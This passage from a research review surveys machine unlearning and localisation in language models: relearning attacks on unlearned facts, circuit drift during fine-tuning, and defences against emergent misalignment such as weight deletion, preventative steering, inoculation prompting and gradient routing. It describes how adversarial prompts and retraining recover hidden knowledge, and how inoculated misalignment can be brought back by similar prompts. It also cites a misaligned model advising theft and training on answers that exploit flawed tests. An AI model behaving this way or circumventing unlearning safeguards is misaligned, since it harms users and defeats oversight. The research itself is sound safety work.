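To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on personal details from people outside the forget and retain sets. They then asked it about each of the 100 people in the forget set up to 200 times and counted the people whose details leaked at least once. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did, even though it doesn't use the location of the stored details. SimNPO and the oracle leaked the same people's licence details, so some records may just be hard to remove.

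The 7B result for SimNPO calls for some caution because the method lowered that model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points. A model that has lost so much general ability may leak little for reasons unrelated to erasure.

The attack was also limited because it trained only the last two layers, where the researchers had planted nothing. It therefore tested whether those layers could recover details that earlier layers still supplied, whereas an attacker who has the weights can retrain every layer. However, the attack used questions in the same format as the forgotten ones, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that similar structure matters more for recovery than similar topics. The attack also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in that paper LoRA recovered forgotten material faster than full retraining did.

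### Why the two results can both be true

Lee and colleagues ran the same method in two places, which isolates the effect of location. In *LACUNA*, the oracle differs from its rivals in its loss and training settings as well as its location. *LACUNA* reports no results, even in its appendices, for gradient difference applied to an equally large random set of the other weights, which would isolate location, or to the whole model. The oracle's success therefore shows that a simple method works well in the right place, but not that it would have failed elsewhere.

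| | Lee and colleagues | *LACUNA* |
|---|---|---|
| Where the forget set is | 10% of value vectors | 15% of single weights, in attention and MLP layers |
| Where the retain set is | Spread over all weights | In a separate 15% |
| Comparison | Same method, different location | Different methods |
| Relearning test | No | Yes, in the last two layers |

The form of the planted location probably matters less than it seems. *LACUNA* scatters the planted weights, so almost every neuron and attention head contains some of them. A different random 15% of the weights would sit in the same neurons and heads, and should be able to compensate at least as easily as the wrong value vectors did in the other study. This suggests that a random mask would have done well on the forget and retain scores, though perhaps not in the relearning test.

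The treatment of the retain set may explain more. Lee and colleagues taught their models the retain set first, using every weight, so the planted vectors also hold some of what the model should keep. Editing those vectors can damage retained facts, just as editing other weights can. In *LACUNA*, knowledge about the retained people is stored in separate weights that the oracle can't change, so it can train aggressively against the forget set with little risk to that knowledge. Ordinary training doesn't separate wanted and unwanted knowledge like this, so Lee and colleagues' setup is probably more realistic on this point.

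The effect of the planted vector, which adds 4 to a logit, can be removed either by deleting the vector or by training another neuron to add −4. Both models then give the same answers. But if later fine-tuning weakens the second neuron from −4 to −1, the fact regains 3 of its 4 logits, only in the model that still has the planted vector. Location can therefore affect how long the removal lasts even when it makes no difference to the first study's measurements.

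That changing the right weights makes removal last remains a prediction. Testing it would mean retraining both versions of the models from step 4 of the first study. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a suitable test, motivated by dangerous knowledge such as how to make bioweapons. An attacker receives some of the removed facts and tries to recover others that nobody could guess from them. If retraining on some invented birthplaces brings back different ones, the information must still have been in the weights. Guo and colleagues' earlier experiment gives a reason to doubt the prediction. Edits to random components resisted relearning almost as well as edits to the fact-lookup layers, although nobody knew the true location of the facts in that experiment.

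### What unlearning leaves in the weights

Studies of ordinary models support the idea that unlearning tends to add an opposing effect. In *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched the 352,256 value vectors in each of Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B for vectors that clearly stand for one concept. After an automatic filter, GPT-4 rated how clearly each vector's 200 most-promoted tokens express a concept, and the researchers checked the best candidates by hand. For example, one vector in Llama's layer 20 promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand". They kept a vector only if adding noise to it changed the model's answers about that vector's concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 concept vectors, which form the ConceptVectors benchmark.

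They then used several methods to make the models unlearn each concept. Fine-tuning greatly changed the answers but barely changed the vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the originals. In Llama, the sets of tokens the vectors promote were at least 98% the same. Restricting training to the matrices that contain the value vectors made little difference. MEMIT changed the vectors more, lowering their cosine similarity to between 0.90 and 0.96.

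Unlearning with DPO hid the knowledge by reducing the relevant vector's activation, and an adversarial prompt could reverse most of that reduction. On questions about ten concepts, the vector's average activation in Llama fell from 2.50 to 1.42 after unlearning. Adding a prompt designed to get round the unlearning raised it to as much as 2.16.

For comparison, Hong and colleagues damaged each concept's vector by adding noise to it and then training only that vector to make the model forget the concept. They scored answers by how closely the wording matched the original model's, with 1 for identical text. Damaging the right vector lowered Llama's score on the target questions to 0.46, while damaging a random concept's vector left it close to 1. This is strong evidence that location matters, because the two treatments differ only in which concept's vector they damage.

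However, the side effects were large. Llama's score on unrelated concepts fell to 0.53, not far above the 0.46 for the target concept. In a later test on ten concepts, the researchers varied the strength of the edit and found settings that kept the unrelated score between 0.7 and 0.8, while adversarial prompts could not raise the target score above 0.05. At a similar unrelated score, the other methods left Llama much easier to attack.

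The benchmark also favours this approach, because it includes only concepts with an identifiable vector that had already passed a damage test. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the direct edit as an upper limit on what unlearning could achieve on the benchmark. They tested the edit against adversarial prompts but not retraining.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, did retrain their models, and looked for neurons that hide an answer without erasing it. They scored each neuron's influence much as Orgad and colleagues had scored weights, multiplying its activation by the gradient of the answer's probability. The score is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Erasure should shrink the positive influences, but in Llama-3.2-3B most unlearning methods mainly strengthened the negative ones. Yang and colleagues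 call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons". After unlearning with the gradient difference method, these neurons appeared mostly in the parts of attention heads that determine which earlier tokens a head attends to, which suggests that the model had learned to stop passing information between tokens.

The forget set consisted of multiple-choice questions about celebrities. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model on 10% or 30% of these questions and tested it on the remaining ones that it had answered wrongly before retraining. The table shows the share of these test questions it then answered correctly. KLUE is a localised method that applies gradient difference to a selected 10% of the MLP neurons.

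| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, 10% | Llama-3.2-3B, 30% | Qwen-2.5-3B, 10% | Qwen-2.5-3B, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 54.8% | 27.8% | 42.9% |
| KLUE | 57.1% | 63.0% | 33.3% | 47.9% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.3% | 47.9% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 29.4% |

Guessing among the three options would score about 33%, so only scores well above that are good evidence that the knowledge survived. The forget set also had only about 33 questions before the exclusions, so a single answer can change a score by several points.

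Localising did not help here. KLUE's models recovered slightly more than those trained with ordinary gradient difference in all four columns, and they recovered only slightly less in a test on TOFU. Nobody knows where these models store facts about celebrities, so KLUE may have targeted the wrong neurons.

SSIUU, the researchers' own method, adds a penalty to gradient difference whenever training changes the influence of weights that already work against the answer. This steers training away from masking the fact and towards reducing the influences that support the answer. SSIUU has to measure influences inside the model throughout training, but nobody has to decide beforehand where the fact is stored. Its low scores in the table suggest that restricting how the model forgets can make removal last longer even without that decision.

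### Predicting which removals will last

There is also a theoretical reason why the location of a change might affect how long it lasts. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distance Is Not Enough* that fine-tuning changes a weight only if the training text activates its input. If an input is active for forgotten material but inactive for retained material, fine-tuning on retained material can't change the weights attached to that input, so an edit to those weights should survive. The argument is weaker if the attacker also has some of the forgotten material, which activates the input again.

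They turned this into a score that needs no retraining. For a weight *W*ᵢⱼ with input *j*, its importance to the forget set is

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{\text{forget}}}{x_j^{\text{retain}} + \epsilon}$$

Here *x* measures how active the input is on each set, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Swapping the two sets gives the weight's importance to the retain set. The final score is high when unlearning concentrates its changes on weights important to the forget set and leaves those important to the retain set alone.

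Across 30 unlearned models, those with higher scores relearned less (a rank correlation of −0.78), even when the attacker had both forget and retain data. The total distance the weights had moved predicted relearning less well (−0.36). But the score is much higher for methods that delete weights than for ordinary fine-tuning, and it distinguishes poorly between different kinds of fine-tuning. Part of the correlation may therefore come from whether a method deletes weights or retrains them, rather than from which weights it changes.

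Chen and colleagues also used this idea to build an unlearning method that sets a small share of selected MLP weights to zero. They compared it with NPO on TOFU, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at nearly equal general performance (0.494 and 0.487). After retraining on both forget and retain data, extraction strength rose from 0.099 to 0.201 with their method and from 0.126 to 0.331 with NPO.

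Their control for location was weak. They added random noise to every MLP weight in a larger model, moving the weights about as far in total as their method had. The noise hardly affected the knowledge they wanted to remove, so there was little for retraining to restore. A better control for location would have set the same number of weights to zero but chosen them at random.

### From planted facts to harmful behaviour

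The clearest similarity between facts and toxicity is that training to remove them leaves the related vectors nearly unchanged. This was true of GPT-2's toxic value vectors after DPO and of the concept vectors in Llama and OLMo after unlearning. Hong and colleagues draw this parallel too. They found vectors for offensive and harmful concepts and expect that ablating them would make models harder to misuse, but the examples they report testing are everyday concepts such as Netflix and the Olympic Games.

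The advantages of knowing where a model stores an invented driver's licence number may not extend to behaviours like toxicity. Nothing else the model does depends on the invented number, but toxicity is entangled with the ability to recognise insults. Even someone who knew every weight involved in toxicity might be unable to change them without damaging that ability.

Dangerous technical knowledge falls between the two. Chen and colleagues tested their method on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially answered 58% correctly. Their method lowered the score to 43%, and it was 42% after fine-tuning on harmless data, whereas the score after RMU rose from 48% to 55%. The removal lasted but was far from complete, since guessing would give 25%. Their method also lowered the model's MMLU score from 79% to 67%, while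 RMU lowered it by less than one point.

None of these studies planted a harmful behaviour. Researchers could do this by training a model to produce abuse while letting only chosen weights change. They could then unlearn the abuse in those weights in one copy of the model and in a random set of the same size in another, and retrain both copies to see how easily it returns. Even if removal clearly lasted longer in the first copy, the result would probably overstate the value of localisation for ordinary toxicity, which a model learns from many kinds of text with all its weights free to change.

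*LACUNA* acknowledges that ordinary models may not store memories in one place, and suggests confining sensitive material to chosen weights during the original training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained this way took 350 steps of fine-tuning to recover the forgotten material, compared with 50 for a model to which the unlearning method RMU was applied after training.

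## Whether a map of the model can guide safety fine-tuning

In the planted-fact experiments, researchers knew where the facts were because they had controlled the training that put them there. A developer about to fine-tune an ordinary model has to search for the parts that perform a task. Fine-tuning may then shift the task to other parts, so a map that was accurate at the start could be out of date by the end.

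*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked this shift in two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It also tested whether training only the located parts works better than training randomly chosen ones.

### How circuits move during fine-tuning

The five training tasks included arithmetic, true-or-false logic and choosing the right pronoun for a name. While learning each task, the model also had to keep answering OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers looked for the task's circuit at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data. A circuit is the set of components and connections that most affect the answers. Each component was a single weight matrix, and there are four of these in each attention head and two in each MLP layer.

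They used activation patching to measure the effect *I* of each connection from component *i* to component *j*, then compared the effects before and after training:

$$\text{Circuit distance} = \sum_{(i,j)} \left| I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) \right|$$

If one connection's effect falls from 0.6 to 0.1 and another's rises from 0 to 0.4, together they add 0.9 to the distance.

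The circuits moved in every task, even when the model could already answer all the training examples. Chen and colleagues compared two skills with two sets of facts to find out which circuits move most. One skill was induction, or continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The other was reversing a list. The attention parts of the circuits moved by 1.5 to 1.6 on the paper's scale for the skills and by 1.1 to 1.2 for the facts. The MLP parts moved by 0.7 to 0.8 for the skills and by 0.4 to 0.5 for the facts. The researchers conclude that skills depend mainly on attention and tend to move, while knowledge depends mainly on MLP layers and mostly stays where it is.

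This comparison may make MLP layers look more stable than they are. One MLP matrix holds weights for thousands of neurons, so a task could move between those neurons without counting as a change of component. An attention matrix belongs to a single head, so a move between heads does count as one. The pattern also did not hold in the pronoun task, where the MLP parts moved slightly more than the attention parts.

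### Training 800 located components or 800 random ones

For the main test, Chen and colleagues located 800 components, roughly a fifth of the total, and trained only those. They compared this with training 800 random components that had the same mix of attention and MLP matrices, and with training the whole model.

Training only the located components worked better on arithmetic than training the whole model, but it had no substantial advantage over training randomly chosen components. The researchers suggest that training fewer weights makes the task easier to learn, whichever weights they are. Restricting training also made the circuits move more than full fine-tuning did, and a map is less useful as a guide if the circuits move during training.

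The test provides little evidence on whether localisation protects other abilities. In the arithmetic runs with restricted training, the models scored between 24% and 27% on OpenBookQA, which has four options per question, so they did about as well as guessing. The paper also gives inconsistent accounts of the arithmetic results. In one place accuracy never exceeds its starting level, and in another full fine-tuning raises it by 33 percentage points.

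Chen and colleagues think the located set fails because it leaves out components that matter little before training but would matter a lot afterwards if they weren't frozen. If so, a larger set should help, and they report that located components did beat random ones once there were 3,000 to 3,500 of them. However, that is nearly 80% of all components, so training them is close to ordinary fine-tuning. The gain was also small. Across all the sizes they tried, arithmetic accuracy ranged from 71% to 76% with located components and from 72% to 75% with random ones.

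A second test supports their explanation better. They fine-tuned the whole model, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then returned to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. This gave a clear advantage on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. Location can therefore matter, but the useful map was the one made after training, so a developer would need a full trial run to obtain it. The researchers tested the idea only on arithmetic.

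They think gradients could replace the trial run, because a gradient shows which way training is about to push each weight. Circuits they found with a gradient method moved less during training than circuits found with two other methods. The gradient method also gave the best accuracy of the three on the pronoun task (91%, against 88% and 84%), but not on arithmetic.

### Unlearning biology and unlearning a pattern

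Many studies of unlearning and fact editing report that localisation works much better than random choice. Chen and colleagues call this an "illusion of effectiveness" because, they argue, those studies mostly test factual knowledge, which happens to stay in the same part of the model during training. To check this, they made a model unlearn either hazardous biology knowledge or the induction skill. "Forgetting" in the table is the share of questions on the unlearned task that the model got wrong.

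| Unlearned task | Components trained | Forgetting | OpenBookQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 68.5% | 46.7% |
| Biology | Random | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| Biology | Located | 73.6% | 45.7% |
| Induction | All | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Induction | Random | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Induction | Located | 95.5% | 36.7% |

The located components beat the random ones by 2.0 points of forgetting and 1.6 points of retained accuracy in biology, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 points in induction. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are too small to explain why other studies found large benefits. The biology test also makes it hard for any method to score much better than the others, since a model that guesses among four options gets 75% wrong.

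Lee, Hwang and colleagues planted facts in known MLP value vectors, yet unlearning worked no better there than elsewhere, which is a further problem for this explanation. Even if knowledge stays in place, training the parameters that hold it may not help.

### Deleting weights before fine-tuning

Training only the components a map identifies can succeed only if the map includes everything the model needs in order to learn. A map used to block an unwanted result of training can be incomplete, as long as it includes something the unwanted behaviour depends on.

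Orgad and colleagues tried this with emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on nothing but bad medical advice, for example, a model told a user who was fed up with their husband to consider stealing from him. The researchers wanted to let a model learn the narrow behaviour without this spread to other subjects:

1. They took a model fine-tuned on one of three subjects (bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky financial advice) and collected its answers on that subject.
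2. They used those answers to score weights, with the method they had applied to harmful answers.
3. They set the selected weights, at most one in 10,000, to zero before fine-tuning.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the same subject or a different one.
5. They counted misaligned answers to open-ended questions, ignoring any that concerned the training subject.

Emergent misalignment fell in all three models and for all three subjects. Deleting weights chosen using one subject usually reduced the misalignment caused by another, so the spread of misalignment seems to depend partly on shared weights. Deleting random weights of similar sizes had no such effect. Deleting the weights behind harmful answers, a more demanding control, helped only occasionally.

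Models with and without the deletion learned the narrow behaviour about equally well on the prompts that the researchers had used to choose the weights, so the deletion did not simply stop the models from learning. It did have some side effects. For example, deleting the weights for extreme sports significantly reduced Qwen2.5-14B's coding ability.

The answers used for this selection came from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so the selection, like Chen and colleagues' later circuit, used information from a trial run. That may be part of why it worked.

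*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control misaligned behaviour, left them in the model, and discouraged fine-tuning from strengthening them. In six subject areas, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the intended task. But the misalignment returned when fine-tuning continued for long enough, apparently through other features or layers. The same could happen after deletion, since further training can recreate the behaviour using the remaining weights.

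Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. The method finds directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts and removes them during training, so that the model can't rely on those concepts to fit the training data.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventative steering, also from 2025, does the reverse and adds the unwanted trait during training. It uses a persona vector, which is a direction in the residual stream associated with a trait such as "evil". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe how to find one. A model answers the same kind of questions with an evil persona and without it, a judge model discards answers that don't fit, and the researchers subtract one set's average activations from the other's:

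$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{not evil}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \epsilon\mathbf{v}$$

During fine-tuning, the method adds a vector to the residual stream **h** at one layer to produce **h̃**, with ε setting the strength. It stops adding the vector after training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the training examples requires an activation of 5 along the evil direction and the model starts at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce the 5. If the steering vector supplies the 5 during training, the weights don't need to produce any of it, and the activation returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 8, training pushes the activation produced by the weights towards −3, and the model is less evil than the original once the vector is removed.

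Grant and colleagues found signs of this overcompensation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers, both with and without the added vector, and then measured the model's activations along the evil direction with no vector added. Ordinary training had raised these activations by 5.7, while training with the vector had lowered them by 7.0.

Steering with the evil vector worked much better than steering with a random one. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the model an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, and steering with the evil vector lowered this to 33.3. The model kept 98% of the trait with a random vector of the same length and 95% with a vector for sycophancy.

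Even knowing the direction, they could not prevent the trait with every method they tried. In a separate test, they removed the part of the training signal that lay along the evil direction, and the model still became about as evil (89.6, compared with 90.0). The model must therefore be able to learn the trait through other directions. When they instead forced the signal to push against the evil direction throughout the network, the score fell to 0.5, but the text became incoherent if they trained for more than one pass through the data.

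They also used the original model to predict some results before training. By checking how each vector changed the training signal, they correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The check isn't fully reliable, because a vector for hallucination changed the signal strongly, yet the model's hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

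### Copying attention heads from the original model

An exploratory forum post from August 2026 describes a repair made after fine-tuning. Its author ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice alongside the original model on the same questions, and replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with those of the original. The author searched 1,008 components, made up of attention heads and slices of MLP layers, and chose 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. A judge model rated 27 of 36 answers safe after the repair, compared with 3 before it and 30 for the original model.

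The fine-tuning had changed only MLP weights, but the search selected only attention heads. The parts that training changed most were, if anything, slightly less useful to replace than the others. Comparing the two sets of weights would therefore have led a developer to replace the wrong parts.

Replacing the located heads also worked better than replacing 17 random parts, but the author compared them only on multiple-choice questions. Replacing the located heads shifted the model towards safe answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for the random parts. It also shifted the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3 logits, so the edit was not specific to medicine.

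The experiment used one random seed and a few dozen questions, and the author asks readers to treat the numbers as examples rather than measurements. A similar repair of Llama-3.1-8B made 19 of 30 answers safe, but only after the author adjusted a search setting. The method also needs both models in memory. Putting three safe example answers in the prompt is much simpler and produced 23 safe answers out of 36 in Qwen. However, 9 answers were unsafe, compared with 1 after the repair.

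### A method that needs no location

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, control what a model learns without looking inside it. They train the model on examples that each include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without it but still often used capitals.

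Their explanation resembles the one for preventative steering. If the instruction already accounts for the Spanish in the examples, fitting them requires less change to the model's general behaviour.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, on answers that exploit flawed tests, or on strange tastes in art and music. The model still learned each narrow behaviour. The wording mattered, just as the direction of the steering vector did. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention faulty code did not prevent the misalignment caused by insecure code.

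A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), argues that inoculation prompting is preferable to steering because developers only have to change the prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites reinforcement learning work in which inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

Inoculation often suppresses the misalignment rather than erasing it. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training, could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation the leading defence against emergent misalignment, but cites evidence that restoring or rewording the training instruction brings the misalignment back. *Conditional misalignment* reports that harmless prompts resembling the instruction can also bring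 it back.

Inoculation can also suppress traits the developer wants. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) identifies such a case and proposes leaving the instruction off a subset of examples that show only the wanted behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small set of added weights trained to express the unwanted trait. Neither method requires finding where the original model implements the trait.

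### Comparing located and unlocated methods

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly bad answers in four subjects. They tested steering, inoculation and a third defence on the same data. The third defence mixes in ordinary examples to which a misaligned model assigns much lower probability than an aligned one does. It leaves out refusals and adds only 5% to the data.

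In each cell below, the first figure is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the share of bad answers in the subject the model was trained on. A selective defence lowers the first figure without changing the second.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 51.6% | 25.3% / 22.7% | 19.8% / 51.7% | 26.3% / 16.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.1% / 51.3% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.8% / 6.2% |
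| Inoculation prompting | 1.9% / 53.2% | 16.5% / 18.1% | 9.8% / 52.5% | 17.9% / 14.7% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 0.3% / 52.8% | 0.8% / 21.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

Steering prevented far more general misalignment than inoculation did, but in three subjects it also stopped the model from learning much of what the training data taught. The selected examples reduced general misalignment by 94% on average, compared with 97% for steering, and left the narrow behaviour in place. Choosing them requires misaligned models, but no knowledge of where those models differ from the aligned one. Each figure comes from a single run. Inoculation worked better in the 32-billion-parameter version of the model.

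Steering failed when Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller Qwen model mathematics. Ordinary training raised accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added at a low strength, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a higher strength it fell to 38%. Neither inoculation nor randomly chosen ordinary examples, a simpler alternative to the selected ones, interfered with learning. A plausible reason steering failed is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and the vector makes those attempts worse.

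Grant and colleagues' comparison was more favourable to inoculation. They set the strength of each method so that both interfered about equally with learning a harmless habit, writing in capitals. On strongly evil training data, the two methods prevented about the same amount of the trait in the Qwen model, with scores of 33.3 for steering and 31.6 for inoculation (lower is better). In Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation did much better, scoring 0.9 against 55.8 for steering. At these settings, both methods also roughly halved how much the Qwen model wrote in capitals, so neither was very selective.

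Steering had a clear advantage when the model was already evil. Compared with further training on evil data without a defence, steering lowered the score by 61.0 points and inoculation lowered it by 0.7. Inoculation did somewhat better in tests that used one fixed instruction instead of rotating among three, but steering still removed much more of the existing trait. The located direction is therefore most useful when a developer wants to remove a trait as well as avoid teaching it. Orgad and colleagues compared their deletions only with other deletions, so it is not yet known whether deletion, inoculation or steering works best.

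### Whether toxicity behaves like a skill or like knowledge

Chen and colleagues did not test toxicity, which doesn't fit neatly into either of their categories. Abusive vocabulary looks like knowledge, since much of it is in MLP value vectors that DPO barely changes. Using it at the right moment looks more like a skill, because it depends on who is being addressed and what came earlier in the text, and attention heads carry that information between tokens.

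Orgad and colleagues' work on harmful answers also suggests that producing such answers is partly a skill, separate from knowing the subject matter. Retraining on just 30 harmful examples restored much of the deleted ability, and so few examples could hardly have retaught the models the subject matter.

Safety training seems to change mainly the skill, so a map of the toxic neurons should stay accurate during DPO, as Chen and colleagues' findings about MLP layers would suggest. But Yang, Sondej and colleagues found that these neurons account for only a small part of DPO's effect, so even an accurate map of them is a poor guide to what should be trained. A developer who trained only those neurons would freeze most of the parts DPO normally uses.

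On this evidence, developers have little reason to confine training against toxicity to the neurons that produce it. If they want to train fewer weights to protect other abilities, a random selection may work as well. A located direction is more promising when the data a developer needs for some other purpose also contain abuse. Steering the model towards toxicity during that training might keep it from learning to be toxic, although selected ordinary examples might work just as well.

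A direct test would be to train three copies of a model with DPO, updating the same number of components in each. These would be components located before training in the first copy, components located after a trial run in the second, and random components in the third. If the second copy became less toxic than the other two, and stayed that way after brief retraining on toxic text, Chen and colleagues' explanation would hold for toxicity as well.

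## Fixing the location during training instead of finding it afterwards

A behaviour that a model learns in ordinary training may have no single location, and if it has one, that location can move during fine-tuning. Developers who control the original training can avoid searching for it by choosing a part of the network in advance, making the model learn the unwanted material there, and deleting that part when training ends. *LACUNA* used the same kind of training to plant details about invented people in chosen weights.

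The method comes from *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. An example leaves weights unchanged where its mask is 0 and updates them as usual where its mask is 1. The whole network still contributes to the prediction.

Controlling how a model learns to predict one word can be enough to create a location for that word and related ones. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model from scratch and, in 13 of its 20 layers, restricted learning from predictions of the token "California" to one number in the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number were forms of "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although the restriction had never applied to the other states.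 Raising the number made the model write about California.

One way to remove an ability is to add extra neurons to some layers, route the unwanted material to them during training, and then delete them. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, researchers routed just 20 words related to virology, such as "RNA" and "herpes", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting the neurons damaged the model badly, raising its loss on ordinary web text by 1.9, so they repaired it by training it briefly on such text. They then retrained it on two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed words out of the calculation barely changed the result, so the neurons had absorbed more about virology than those words.

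### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking. Its main experiment trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. A topic classifier picked out the biology articles. The researchers marked a random 10% of the other articles as safe and left the rest unlabelled. Each group had its own training rule:

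| Text | Forward pass (prediction) | Backward pass (learning) | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Whole network | Gradients of all unreserved weights set to zero | Reserved |
| Labelled as safe | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Unreserved |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Normal | Both |

The rule for biology puts the knowledge in the reserved weights. The rule for safe text trains the rest of the network to work without those weights, which limits the kind of damage that Cloud and colleagues had to repair. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

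The original method masked the gradients of activations. This blocked the learning signal travelling back through the network, which disturbed the training of other weights. The method also still let some unreserved weights learn from the unwanted text. Selective Gradient Masking calculates all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the weights change.

A classifier will miss some biology text, and training on the missed text can change any weight in the network. Much of the knowledge still seems to end up in the reserved part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Their explanation is that the labelled examples create useful features in the reserved part, and those features then help to predict similar unlabelled text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

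The size of the learning signal shows why. If the model gives the right next token a probability *p*, and *z* is that token's logit, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unreserved weights alone would give the next word of an unlabelled biology article a probability of 0.1, so the signal would have a size of 0.9. If the reserved neurons raise the probability to 0.8, the signal shrinks to 0.2, and the unreserved weights learn much less from the article. The reserved neurons receive the weaker signal too, but they are strongly active on this text, and a neuron's value vector changes in proportion to its activation.

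*Beyond Data Filtering* measured how much unwanted knowledge ends up outside the part of the network reserved for it. The researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted material, and left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. The method's leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

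The direct evidence for the mechanism is less clear. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did, as the absorption account predicts. But it changed the unreserved weights almost as much as English did, so the size of the updates cannot fully explain the low leakage. The missing labels were also chosen at random, whereas real classifiers tend to miss subtle cases, which may have less in common with the labelled ones.

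### What deleting biology cost

*Beyond Data Filtering* compared the method with leaving text out of the training data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table converts each model's loss into training compute. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model would predict the text equally well after 5% of its training. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps each model needed to match a model trained on everything at predicting biology text.

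| Treatment | Penalty on biology | Penalty on related subjects | Penalty on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less compute would. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on other articles.

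The masked model took as long to relearn as a strictly filtered one, but some of the removal was still shallow. At first, the masked model relearned biology faster than a weakly filtered model that was equally good at general knowledge, and only later did the two relearn at the same rate.

The reserved weights had no special connection with biology before training, so the random-location control used throughout the localisation studies has to be adapted. The equivalent control here is to delete a part of the same size from a model that had the extra weights but no routing. An experiment on cheating, described below, included this control.

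### The cost of shared structure

Selective Gradient Masking also changes how a model represents biology outside the reserved weights. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used this effect to test a common assumption about entanglement, that removing knowledge does more damage when it shares structure with knowledge the model should keep. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, either of which could explain their results. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model:

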